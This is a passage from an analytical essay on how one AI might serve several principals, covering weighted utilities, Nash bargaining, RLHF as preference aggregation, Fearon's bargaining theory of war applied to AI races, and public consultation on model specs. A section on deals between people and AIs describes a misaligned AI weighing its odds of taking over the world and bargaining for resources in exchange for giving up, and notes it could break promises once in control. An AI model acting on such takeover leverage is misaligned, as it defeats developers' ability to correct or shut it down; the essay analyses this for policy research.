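With linear utilities, no weight reliably produces a compromise. If Alice's weight is 0.501, she gets everything; if it is 0.499, Bob does; and if it is exactly 0.5, every split has the same weighted sum. Critch suggests altering the utilities slightly so that the frontier curves, which would let the principals aim at a particular point on it. This works in principle, but after a slight change they would have to set the weights very accurately, as the last row of the table shows.

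The units of utility matter as much as the weights. If we double all of Bob's utility numbers, he still makes the same choices between gambles, so the new numbers describe his preferences equally well. But doubling them affects the sum in the same way as doubling his weight from 0.4 to 0.8. Alice's share then drops from 69% to 36% with square-root utilities, from 98% to 5% with s^0.9, and from 100% to 0% with linear utilities. An AI that adds up utilities therefore needs a common scale, such as 0 for a party's worst outcome and 1 for its best, and any error in placing the ends of the scale can greatly change the result.

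Another option is to keep the weights but guarantee each person a minimum utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues study AIs that maximize total utility under such a guarantee. One minimum they propose is what each person would get from a random dictatorship, which would ensure that Bob does no worse than under the lottery. They prove that such a minimum works like extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below it. With s^0.9, Bob's weight would rise from 0.4 to about 0.57, and he would get 36% of the stock. He would be just as well off as under the lottery, and the whole gain would go to Alice, whose utility would rise from 0.6 to 0.67.

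### Adding up logarithms

The AI could instead maximize the weighted sum of the logarithms of the parties' utilities. With linear utilities, it would maximize 0.6 ln s + 0.4 ln(1 − s). The best split satisfies 0.6/s = 0.4/(1 − s), so s = 0.6. Each party gets a share equal to its weight, which is also its expected share under the lottery. If the utilities are s^0.9 or √s, the split is still 60/40, because taking logarithms turns the exponent into a constant multiplier. With these utilities, both parties strictly prefer the split to the lottery.

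This protection extends beyond dividing a stock. Suppose each party gets a utility of 0 when the other dictates and 1 when it dictates, and the AI's best choice gives Alice a utility of u. If the AI adds a small chance ε that Alice dictates, her utility rises by a fraction ε(1 − u)/u and Bob's falls by a fraction ε. The weighted sum of logarithms therefore changes by about 0.6ε(1 − u)/u − 0.4ε. Because the original choice was the best one, this change can't be positive, so u must be at least 0.6. The same argument gives Bob at least 0.4.

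With equal weights, this is Nash's bargaining rule, since maximizing a sum of logarithms is the same as maximizing a product. The choice of units no longer matters, because doubling Bob's utility numbers only adds a constant to the sum, but the result does depend on where each party's utility scale has its zero. Suppose both parties have linear utilities, but the AI counts Bob as having 0.5 even if he gets none of the stock. It then maximizes 0.6 ln s + 0.4 ln(1.5 − s), and Bob's share falls from 40% to 10%. Nash sets each party's zero at what it would get without an agreement, which gives a party a reason to exaggerate how well it would do alone.

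Taking logarithms also violates one of Harsanyi's conditions, and which one depends on whether the AI takes them before or after averaging. If it takes the logarithm of each possible result and then averages, it violates Pareto indifference, because it strictly prefers a sure 60/40 split to the lottery even when Alice and Bob have linear utilities and are indifferent between the two. If it averages first and then takes logarithms, it respects their indifference but no longer maximizes an expected utility of its own.

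A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, would reject logarithms for this reason. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more.) It argues that designers should trust the simple axioms over the intuition that an AI's utility function needs a term for equality, because people's ideas about how to share goods may be a poor guide to sharing utility. This is a good reply when the parties are clearly risk-averse, because their utilities already favour spreading goods around. But when utilities are linear and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, Bob has no reason to accept an AI built on those axioms if he could have the lottery instead.

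### Should a group ever prefer a coin toss?

Peitler, whose rule for arbitrators adds up utilities scaled from 0 to 1, gives a different argument against Nash's rule. His central axiom is that being able to randomize should never make a group strictly better off. If an outcome is among the group's best choices when the group can't draw lots, it must still be among the best when the group can.

Nash's rule fails this test. Suppose one option gives Alice 1 and Bob 0.2, and the other gives Alice 0.2 and Bob 1. Without lotteries, the product of their utilities is 0.2 under both options, so Nash's rule allows either. If a coin toss can decide between the options, each party can expect 0.6, for a product of 0.36, and the rule no longer allows choosing either option outright.

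A second axiom covers the reverse case, where two outcomes are both best, and requires any lottery between them to be best too. Peitler proves that only the sum of scaled utilities satisfies these two axioms and some standard conditions. In the example, equal treatment of the parties makes the two options equally good. The axioms then make every lottery between them equally good too, and they all have a total utility of 1.2. Any other two-person problem with the same highest total fits inside this one once lotteries are allowed, so its best choices must also be those with the highest total.

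One of the standard conditions is weaker than the version Nash used. Under Peitler's rule, removing an unchosen option is guaranteed not to affect the choice only if everyone's best available outcome stays the same. As a result, an unchosen option can change the outcome. Suppose option A gives Alice 1 and Bob 0.3, and option B gives Alice 0.4 and Bob 1. B wins by 1.4 to 1.3. If option C then becomes available, giving Alice 0 and Bob 2 on the old scale, Bob's scale must be halved so that his best option is still worth 1. The totals become 1.15 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. Adding an option that Bob prefers to B therefore makes the AI switch from B to A, which is worse for him.

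The case for tossing a coin is strongest when a single item must go to one of two people with equal claims. If the AI simply gives the item to Alice, Bob never has a chance, whereas a coin toss gives them equal chances. Some writers conclude that a fair chooser should strictly prefer the toss, even if that means not maximizing expected utility. In reply, Peitler imagines an arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret. A secret toss lacks the advantages he grants to a public one, and he sees little reason to prefer it to a direct award.

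This seems a reasonable answer for an arbitrator who can impose a decision, but it is less convincing for principals who have to consent in advance. Before the draw, a secret toss is worth 0.5 to Bob and a direct award to Alice is worth 0, so he has a reason to insist on the toss even if he doesn't care about procedure.

Peitler's rule doesn't prevent corner solutions either. When two risk-neutral people divide a dollar, every split of the full dollar gives the same total utility, even if one person gets all of it. He also analyses a version with unequal weights to represent bargaining power. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, that version gives the whole dollar to the person with the larger weight.

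But Peitler considers only outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as having no agreement. If the principals would draw lots for control when they failed to agree, this requirement rules out any outcome that is worse than the lottery for any of them. With utilities of s^0.9 and a 60/40 lottery, his rule then gives Alice about 60% of the stock, not 98%. The requirement doesn't protect a party who would get nothing without an agreement.

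### Principals with different beliefs

All these rules keep the weights fixed while the AI runs. Critch shows that fixed weights are inefficient when the principals have different beliefs about what the AI will observe. An efficient AI must calculate each principal's expected utility using that principal's own beliefs. It must also multiply each principal's weight by the probability that the principal assigned to what the AI has since observed.

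In the example of the cake that may be red or green, half a cake is worth 20 to each party and a whole cake 30. Whatever colour it sees, an AI with fixed weights gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, gives Bob the whole cake if her weight is below one third, and splits the cake in between. No fixed weights give both parties the 27 they each expect from betting on the colour. Under Critch's rule, both parties can start with a weight of 0.5. If the cake is red, the AI multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, because those are the chances they gave to red. Alice then has nine times Bob's weight, so she gets the whole cake. If the cake is green, Bob gets it because the multipliers are reversed.

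These adjustments build up quickly. Suppose that each day Alice assigns a 60% chance to what ends up happening and Bob assigns it 40%. After ten days, her weight is about 58 times his. If the AI then divides a stock of resources between them, and each person's utility is the square root of the amount they receive, Bob gets only 0.03% of it. Both would have agreed to this in advance because each expected to be the better forecaster.

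If the principals have the same beliefs, the weights never change and Harsanyi's formula applies. If their beliefs differ, an efficient AI can look more like a lottery than a compromise, even though the parties are risk-averse. But Alice and Bob can't both be right to be 90% sure of opposite colours, so at least one of them agrees to give up a sure half of the cake because of a false belief.

Critch assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. But real principals would often have different information, and Critch notes that Alice might then benefit from offering Bob some of her weight in exchange for his information. He leaves such trades, and the incentive to misstate one's beliefs, for later work.

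### Models trained on pooled preferences

Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train language models with RLHF, but they do it by fitting a single score to the annotators' pooled comparisons rather than by adding up utilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the annotators are contractors who don't represent the public, the model follows an implicit rule for combining the contractors' preferences, not society's.

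Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) identify that rule in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. With unlimited data and a separate score for every response, training ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to another one drawn at random. This score measures how often people prefer a response but not how strongly. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer response A, by 0.1 on a utility scale, and 40% strongly prefer B, by 1. If annotators reliably choose the response they prefer, A gets the higher score, even though B would produce far more utility on average.

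The minority's loss also depends on how strongly the developer trains the model towards the higher score. In the standard formula, the model's chance of giving a response is proportional to its original chance multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of training. If 60% of annotators choose A and 40% choose B, A's score is ln 1.5 higher than B's. The table is for a model that was equally likely to give either response before training.

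| Strength of training, β | How often the model gives A | How often it gives B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 1.7% |

These splits are like those an AI with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 chooses when it divides a stock. At a strength of 1, the model behaves like a random dictatorship. At 2, it matches the split for square-root utilities, and at 10 the split for s^0.9, because in each case the result comes from raising 0.6/0.4 to a power. Training can thus turn a modest majority into nearly complete control. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers go further and replace the annotators' answers with the majority's choice before training, which erases the minority's view from the data.

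Wojtowicz and colleagues used real choices to estimate the effects on individuals. RLHF, a random dictatorship and even the model that maximized average utility each left some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses worse off than if the model had picked responses at random. The random dictatorship lost 16% of the attainable welfare for kidney allocation, 26% for chatbot responses, 31% for food donations and 42% for trolley problems, with larger losses where majorities were narrower. But when people's choices were consistent, it also spread welfare most evenly. Floors removed the worst individual losses but lowered the average, and most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

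Because these estimates assume linear utilities, they can't tell us how much a risk-averse person would pay to avoid a draw for permanent control.

### Nash welfare and maximal lotteries

Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, would protect minorities better than an average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare is higher for the first response, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. However, ordinary training data doesn't contain enough information to make this choice. If each annotator makes only one comparison, a population in which nobody cares looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell them apart.

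*TriAlign* (2026) applies the idea to groups of users. It adds the sum of the logarithms of the groups' rewards to the usual objective, because an average alone can favour the majority or the groups that the model already serves well.

A maximal lottery is a random choice of response that, on average, does at least as well as any alternative in a head-to-head vote. Developers can train a model towards it by making the model compete with versions of itself, a method called Nash learning from human feedback. (The name refers to Nash equilibrium, not to Nash's bargaining rule.) If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the maximal lottery picks randomly among the three. But if one response beats every other, the lottery always picks that one. So if there are only two responses and 60% of voters prefer one, that response is always chosen.

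To see how the methods differ, suppose 51% of people rank four responses A, C, D, B, and 49% rank them B, C, D, A. Everyone values their first choice at 1, C at 0.9, D at 0.8 and their last choice at 0.

| Method | Response chosen | Majority's utility | Minority's utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random dictatorship | A 51% of the time, B 49% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Maximal lottery | A | 1 | 0 |
| Highest Borda score | C | 0.9 | 0.9 |
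| Highest Borda score if nobody had suggested D | A | 1 | 0 |
| Highest average utility or Nash welfare | C | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary RLHF can find the compromise here only because D happens to be in the data and everyone prefers C to it. Halpern and colleagues describe a related weakness, in which near-copies of a response change the scores of other responses. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. A model that must score every response with one limited formula can fail more seriously, by ranking one response above another that every annotator prefers to it.

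Maximal lotteries have one proven advantage over RLHF, which is lower distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best attainable average utility and the average utility a method achieves. If η measures how reliably annotators choose the response they like better, then for large η the distortion of RLHF is at least about η and might grow as fast as η². The distortion of a maximal lottery is at most about η/2, and no method that sees only one comparison per annotator can improve on that. But this guarantee only covers average utility, so a maximal lottery can still leave a minority with nothing.

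Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group in a predefined list. Their method lets the model give different groups different answers, which avoids the conflict wherever people don't need the same answer. In tests on human coffee ratings and on ratings generated by language models, it lowered distortion for every group and helped the worst-served group substantially.

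The smaller the smallest group is, the more data is needed. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds a similar problem with MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to help the worst-off group. MaxMin-RLHF performs much worse when some groups supply far less data than others, because the developer knows least about the preferences of the people these methods are meant to protect. SharedRep-RLHF does better by learning traits that the groups share.

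## War and the race to control AI: when the alternative to agreement is a fight

The parties can fall back on a fair lottery only if somebody can run it. Two states that both want control of a powerful AI have no authority above them to do that. If they fail to agree, they may race to build the AI first, or go to war. A race or a war is also a kind of lottery, since either side may win, but both sides lose something by taking part. These losses strengthen the case for compromise and change which compromises the parties can get.

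### A lottery with an entry fee

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when both know beforehand that they will suffer losses. Whatever the result of a war, both sides would have done better to agree on that result without fighting.

In his model, states A and B disagree about how to divide something, such as territory. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Winning everything is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0. Fighting also reduces A's utility by a and B's by b, so war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. With linear utilities, both sides prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − a and p + b.

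Suppose the odds are even and war would lower each side's utility by 0.1, so each expects a utility of 0.4 from fighting. If each side's utility equals its share, both accept any split from 40/60 to 60/40. If utility is instead the square root of the share, a 16% share is as good as fighting, since √0.16 = 0.4, and both accept any split from 16/84 to 84/16.

Parties with linear utility had nothing to gain from a split when the alternative was a coin toss without losses, but they gain here because a split avoids the losses from fighting. Parties that like risk a little can gain too. If utility is the share raised to a power, an even split beats this war for any exponent below about 1.3. Fearon doubts that many leaders like risk more than that, because a leader who kept gambling with the state's survival would eventually lose the state. He names Hitler as a possible exception.

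Fearon measures the costs of war against the value of what the sides are fighting over, so the same destruction counts for less as the prize grows. If control of an AI were so valuable that a war cost each side only 0.01, linear parties would accept only splits between 49/51 and 51/49, while square-root parties would still accept anything from 24/76 to 76/24. At very high stakes, most of the range of acceptable splits therefore comes from risk aversion, which may fade at those stakes. But if a fight could destroy the prize itself, that cost grows with the stakes.

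### Why the terms follow power

The range of acceptable deals depends on who would win a war and who would suffer more from it, not on what is fair. The table holds the harm from war at 0.1 for each side.

| A's chance of winning | A's share in any deal both accept, linear utilities | The same, square-root utilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40% to 60% | 16% to 84% |
| 80% | 70% to 90% | 49% to 99% |
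| 90% | 80% to 100% | 64% to 100% |

In the last row, B expects to get nothing from a war, so it would accept a deal that gives it nothing. The side that a war would hurt less also gets better terms. If each side is equally likely to win but a war would reduce B's payoff by 0.3 and A's by only 0.1, parties with linear utility would accept any deal that gives A between 40% and 80%.

Where the deal falls within the range depends on how A and B bargain. In one version of Fearon's model, A simply takes what it wants, and B must accept this or fight. If A knows B's limit, it takes everything up to that limit. With an 80% chance of winning, A takes 90% if B is linear and 99% if B is square-root, so the caution that makes B easier to reach a deal with also lets A take more.

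Tomasik sees no way around compromises between value systems that give more to those with more power, which he sums up as "might makes right", even though people tend to think that everyone deserves an equal say. He reads Fearon as saying that each side's share of a settlement roughly matches its chance of winning. The model gives only a range around that split, which is wide if the parties are cautious.

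### Secrets and bluffs

If peaceful deals always exist, fights need another explanation. Fearon's first explanation is that each side knows things the other doesn't, such as how strong its army is or how much it would sacrifice, and has reasons to lie about them.

Suppose the odds are even and war would reduce A's payoff by 0.1, but A doesn't know whether it would reduce B's by 0.1 or 0.3. With linear utilities, A can safely demand 60%. It could also demand 80%, which B will accept only if war would reduce its payoff by 0.3. If A is 70% sure of that, the larger demand is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, which is more than 0.6. A therefore demands 80% and accepts a 30% chance of a war that neither side wants.

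B can't prevent this just by announcing that it will fight, because it would say so however much a war would actually hurt it. In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that they wouldn't tolerate an attack on Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect some bluster from St Petersburg. A state can make a warning more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilizing its troops, but that can also make war more likely.

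Risk aversion also makes war less likely. With square-root utilities, A can safely demand 84%, or risk a war by demanding 96%. The extra 12 percentage points are worth so little to A that A takes the risk only if it is more than 89% sure that B will give in.

### When both sides expect to win

The two sides can also disagree about who is likely to win. The next table shows what each would demand if each side gave itself the same chance of winning and war still reduced each side's payoff by 0.1.

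| Chance each side gives itself | Share each demands, linear utilities | Share each demands, square-root utilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40% | 16% |
| 60% | 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 70% | 49% |
| 90% | 80% | 64% |

Linear parties can't agree once each puts its chance of winning above 60%. At 80%, each expects 0.7 from war and demands 70% of the prize. Square-root parties can still agree at 80% because each needs only 49%, but that leaves just 2% of the prize to spare, and no deal is possible if both raise their estimates to 81%. The deal at 80% also depends on the losses from fighting. In a lottery without those losses, each would demand 64%, so both would prefer to bet, as Alice and Bob did on the colour of the cake.

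Fearon, following John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational parties with the same information would agree about the odds, so lasting disagreement must come from secrets or from human limits such as wishful thinking and the difficulty of predicting a war. Tomasik hopes that very rational future agents will mostly settle factual disagreements because each will treat the other's belief as evidence, though a party with a secret may have good reason to keep it.

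In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if his side attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and explaining the plan of attack could have ruined it. Russia turned down repeated Japanese offers because its leaders didn't think Japan would dare to attack. This kind of mistake can prevent a compromise even when there is plenty of room for one, because a side that doesn't expect war sees no need to make concessions.

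### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's second explanation is that the parties may find a good deal but be unable to trust each other to keep it. He compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight face to face, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can safely accept the other's promise.

A large advantage from striking first puts states in the same position. Suppose that whoever attacks first has a 65% chance of winning, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Each side then expects a payoff of 0.55 from a surprise attack. Linear parties would each need 55% to keep the peace, which is impossible, but square-root parties would each need only about 30%. Fearon thinks such advantages more often narrow the range of stable deals than eliminate it.

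A shift in power over time is harder to deal with. Suppose B has an even chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance once A has finished a new weapon. With linear utilities, B expects 0.4 from fighting now. If it waits, a war will be worth nothing to it, and A will be able to take everything. A would promise B 40% to avoid a war today, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it has the weapon. If B's utility is the square root of its share, a promise of 16% would be enough, but A would still have no reason to keep it. B therefore attacks now to avoid having to accept A's terms later, even if it never expects A to attack.

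*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that first-strike advantages, expected shifts in power, and disputes over sources of power all lead to war in the same way. The side that is strong today can secure some amount by fighting. If the other side will soon become much stronger, it cannot credibly promise to give that much later. When fighting destroys 20% of the prize's value, and the parties have linear utility and care about the future nearly as much as the present, Powell's condition implies war if one side's chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

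Powell thinks theories of war rely too heavily on secrets. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After several years of fighting, each side should know a good deal about the other's strength. Britain's leaders became more certain of Hitler's aims during 1939, and this made them less willing to concede. If secrets had been the only problem, better information should have shown them which concessions would satisfy him.

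Both sides may also prefer war if protecting a peaceful split is too expensive. With even odds and war worth 0.4 to each side, an even split is worth 0.5 to linear parties. If each had to spend more than 10% of the prize on weapons to protect its half, both would rather fight. Square-root parties would accept spending up to 34%.

### A prize that cannot be divided

The third explanation is that the parties can't divide the prize. Fearon finds it less convincing than the other two, because states can usually pay each other or trade across issues, as with the flag and the other once-only decisions. They could also draw lots. Mafia bosses seem to have avoided wars between families by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

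Powell argues that an indivisible prize is another problem of trust. Suppose the prize is worth 1, fighting would destroy 20% of it, and each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 0.4 to each side, while a coin toss for the undamaged prize is worth 0.5. For any war over an indivisible prize, some lottery gives each side the same odds without the destruction, so both sides prefer it even if they like risk. Parties to a contract dispute choose binding arbitration over a lawsuit for the same reason. But arbitration has to be binding, and states have no court to enforce it.

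The side that loses the coin toss gets nothing, but its army is intact, so it could still go to war for an expected payoff of 0.4. A war settles who controls the AI because the loser can no longer fight.

Compared with a lottery, this gives a certain compromise an advantage unrelated to attitudes to risk. If the prize is divisible and the parties split it evenly, each has 0.5 and would expect only 0.4 from a war, so neither has a reason to break the agreement as long as the odds stay the same. A random dictatorship always gives the loser a reason to break it. To hold without enforcement, a lottery would have to stop short of dictatorship and leave the loser at least 40% of the prize, or 16% with square-root utilities.

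### What each side gets from the race

Tomasik assumes that an even race to build the first artificial general intelligence does no harm in itself and always leaves one side in control. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that both sides, in their hurry, build an AI that neither can control, and that this would be as bad for each as the other's victory. Each side then has a 40% chance of winning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the race is worth 0.4 to each, so the ranges are the same as for a war that lowers each side's expected value by 0.1.

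That danger encourages a deal only if both sides believe it is real. A developer that thinks it is imaginary will value the race at 0.5. One that also thinks it is ahead may value the race at 0.7 and refuse an even split, even if its rival fears the race.

A party with no chance of building the AI gets nothing from the race. The leaders could reach a deal that is better for both of them and leaves everyone else out, because the model doesn't require them to get the consent of a country that can't compete.

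Of the three explanations for war, broken promises seem the most serious here. Whoever finishes first could quickly gain an overwhelming advantage, which is the kind of shift Powell's condition describes. Tomasik notes that enforcement is hard in the "wild west" of AI development, especially once one faction controls everything unopposed. He sees some hope in the many smaller steps before the race ends, when each side can reward cooperation and punish betrayal. But Fearon's gunslinger example suggests a limit to this approach, because a side that has been eliminated can't punish the betrayal, however long the two sides had cooperated.

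Forethought expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. That would solve the problem, except that the parties need to trust each other before the race ends, and superintelligence arrives only at the end. They might do better to replace their separate projects with one AI that carries out the agreed policy. Fearon similarly argues that rising states can sometimes avoid an attack by handing over or limiting the sources of their new strength.

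Real governments are far from such a deal. After a summit in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to continue talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new dialogue had begun. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik also quotes him as expecting the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release.

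None of this divides control of AI, and President Trump has made clear he doesn't want to share the American lead. The experts interviewed by VOA didn't expect the talks to cover technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. If one side expects to keep its lead and the other expects to close it, their estimates of their own chances of winning may well add up to more than 100%.

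An incident channel deals with a smaller problem. If an AI accidentally broke into a hospital's computers, the country that built it could warn the other country before anyone mistook it for an attack. Even this requires some openness, because both governments would first have to make their own large AI companies report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA.

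### Deals between people and AIs

The same reasoning applies if one of the parties is an AI with aims of its own. Published proposals for such deals describe a misaligned AI that thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over the world and a 10% chance of destroying it by accident, which leaves people a 70% chance of keeping control. The AI offers to give up the attempt in return for 25% of everything, leaving 75% for people. Each side gets 5 percentage points more than it could expect from a fight, because the deal avoids the 10% chance of destruction.

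In the scenario, the developers may then reveal defences the AI didn't know about, which cut its chance of a successful takeover to 5%. The AI's share in a deal falls accordingly. Better security therefore reduces both the risk of a takeover and the amount the developers have to concede to reach a deal.

A much stronger AI might put its chance of taking over by force at 99.9%. It offers people 0.05% of the reachable universe if they let it take over, which leaves it with 99.95%, slightly more than it expects from fighting. If people's utility is the square root of their share, the offer is worth about 0.022 to them. Resisting is worth at most 0.001, and that assumes people win whenever the AI fails. The offer is more than 20 times better than fighting, but it is still a terrible result for people, who by then have already lost almost everything they could have bargained for.

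It is also hard to see why the AI would keep its word, since once in control it could take the last 0.05% as well. A weaker AI would have to trust its developers, who could retrain it or shut it down as soon as it admitted what it wanted. Paying wages to risk-averse AIs depends on the same trust, though the sums are much smaller.

The proposals therefore include ways to make promises believable. Developers could build a record of keeping small agreements, place payments in escrow, or use cryptography to let an AI check what they tell it. To negotiate without revealing secrets to each other, each side could send an AI delegate to a sealed environment. Only the result would come out, and the delegates' memories would be wiped afterwards. But even the result could reveal something, since generous terms for the AI would suggest that it had a good chance of winning a fight. A single company also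 cannot promise a share of the world's resources on behalf of everyone else.

### Threats

So far, each party's fallback has been what it could win for itself. But a party can also improve its bargaining position by making disagreement worse for the other side. Economists use the term "disagreement point" for what each party gets without an agreement, and threats are a way to change it.

In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

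Suppose Alice and Bob have linear utilities and would toss a fair coin for a stock of resources if they failed to agree. Nash's rule then gives each of them half. Now suppose Alice commits to mistreating animals if there is no deal, which would lower her own utility by 0.1 and Bob's by 0.6. Without a deal, Alice's expected utility is now 0.4 and Bob's is −0.1. Nash's rule gives Alice 75% of the stock and Bob 25%, half of what he could expect from the coin toss without the threat. If Alice could make a single final demand, Bob would give her everything, since 0 is still better for him than −0.1.

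Both of them prefer the 75/25 deal to no deal, but that is weak evidence of a good compromise when one party has deliberately made the alternative terrible. A fair lottery is a better standard here, and Bob does worse under the deal than he would under the lottery.

Risk aversion gives Bob some protection. If both utilities are square roots, the same threat leaves him with about 31% of the stock. That is worth 0.55 to him, which is less than the 0.71 he would get from an even split but still more than the coin toss is worth. If the threat would leave him worse off by more than about 0.81, he again does worse than he would with the coin toss.

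Forethought worries about threats even if most of them succeed and nobody has to carry them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to those who are. And if bad outcomes count for more than good ones, using even a small fraction of resources to carry out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. There is very little public evidence on how likely any of this is. Forethought says the public writing on threats is very limited and that it hasn't looked into the subject closely itself. It says researchers hesitate to publish because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

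Bob might announce that he will never give in to threats. If Alice believes him, she has no reason to make a threat that would leave her 0.1 worse off if she carried it out. If she doesn't believe him and carries out the threat, the animals suffer and both of them lose. People who are open to deals with misaligned AIs face the same choice, because a reputation for giving in could give AIs a reason to be dangerous.

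A ban on threats would have to distinguish them from ordinary bargaining, and the distinction isn't clear. A state that points to its army is using its power to hurt, and Fearon's model depends on that power. Forethought is also unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last.

The principals of a shared AI could at least agree that a fair lottery will decide who controls it if their negotiations fail, and have the AI refuse to carry out threats for any of them. Alice could not then use the AI to make failure worse for Bob. She could still threaten him by other means, so the rule protects Bob best if the parties adopt it while the AI is the most powerful tool any of them could use.

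## One assistant for many users: how often its decisions can be shared out

Most people who share an AI today use the same chatbot as millions of others, rather than racing to control it. One company has decided in advance how that chatbot should behave. OpenAI describes the intended behaviour of its GPT models, which power ChatGPT, in its public Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution. In *Claude’s constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith present it as a chance to help powerful AI "embody the best in humanity".

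A shared assistant makes a huge number of small decisions, which its users should find easier to share out than a single one-time decision. But the company that runs it also has to set some rules once, for everybody.

OpenAI and Anthropic both let users change some things and not others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes fixed "root-level" rules from defaults that users or developers can override. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged in a newer version. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic has moved from rigid rules towards principles but keeps a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

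### A thousand people rank the answers

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI tested one way of asking the public about its rules, the Model Spec. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Everyone had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking, without reading the Model Spec itself. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec.

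The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate agreement, because the model had already learned from data about human preferences, and OpenAI thinks this probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

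The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports three of the decisions.

| Proposed change | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic | Adopted | The existing rule was ambiguous |
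| Allow more tailored political content | Declined | Risk of political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI wanted more research and product work first |

The participants judged one prompt at a time, so a company can learn little from their answers about what happens when millions of people use the same rule. Someone who likes a persuasive political message in one conversation may not want a campaign to send out a million of them, each adapted to its reader. OpenAI also concedes that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the model.

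The design also didn't let participants make trades. Someone who cared a lot about erotica and little about politics couldn't concede on politics to get their way on erotica, which is the kind of trade Alice and Bob made with their two yes-or-no decisions.

The participants were not principals in the full sense either, because they couldn't veto anything. If they disagreed with OpenAI, the existing rule stayed in place, and nobody drew lots for control. Ex ante Pareto dominance therefore gave OpenAI no reason to compromise with them. OpenAI had other reasons, including a wish to make its process more legitimate, but it didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

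### Sorting twelve disputed rules

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same OpenAI team, lists twelve rules behind the prompts. The team picked them from the February 2025 Model Spec because people could plausibly disagree about the values involved. The table sorts the rules by how easily users could share the decision. The sorting is the author's, not OpenAI's, and some rules could go in more than one row.

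| Type of decision | Rules | How users could share it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settings each user can choose | "Be empathetic", "Refuse neutrally and succinctly", "Avoid overstepping", "Highlight possible misalignments", "Express uncertainty" | Each user gets a different tone, or more or fewer warnings and caveats |
| Answers that can present several views | "Assume an objective point of view", "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" | One answer includes the arguments of several camps |
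| Budgets of computing time or effort | "Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors" | Nobody wants errors, but checking takes time, which can be divided in any proportion |
| Limits that bind everyone | "Stay in bounds", "Don't respond with erotica or gore" | Hardly at all, unless the limit can differ between groups |
| Behaviour that affects third parties | "Uphold fairness", "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views" | Not among users alone, because other people bear the effects |

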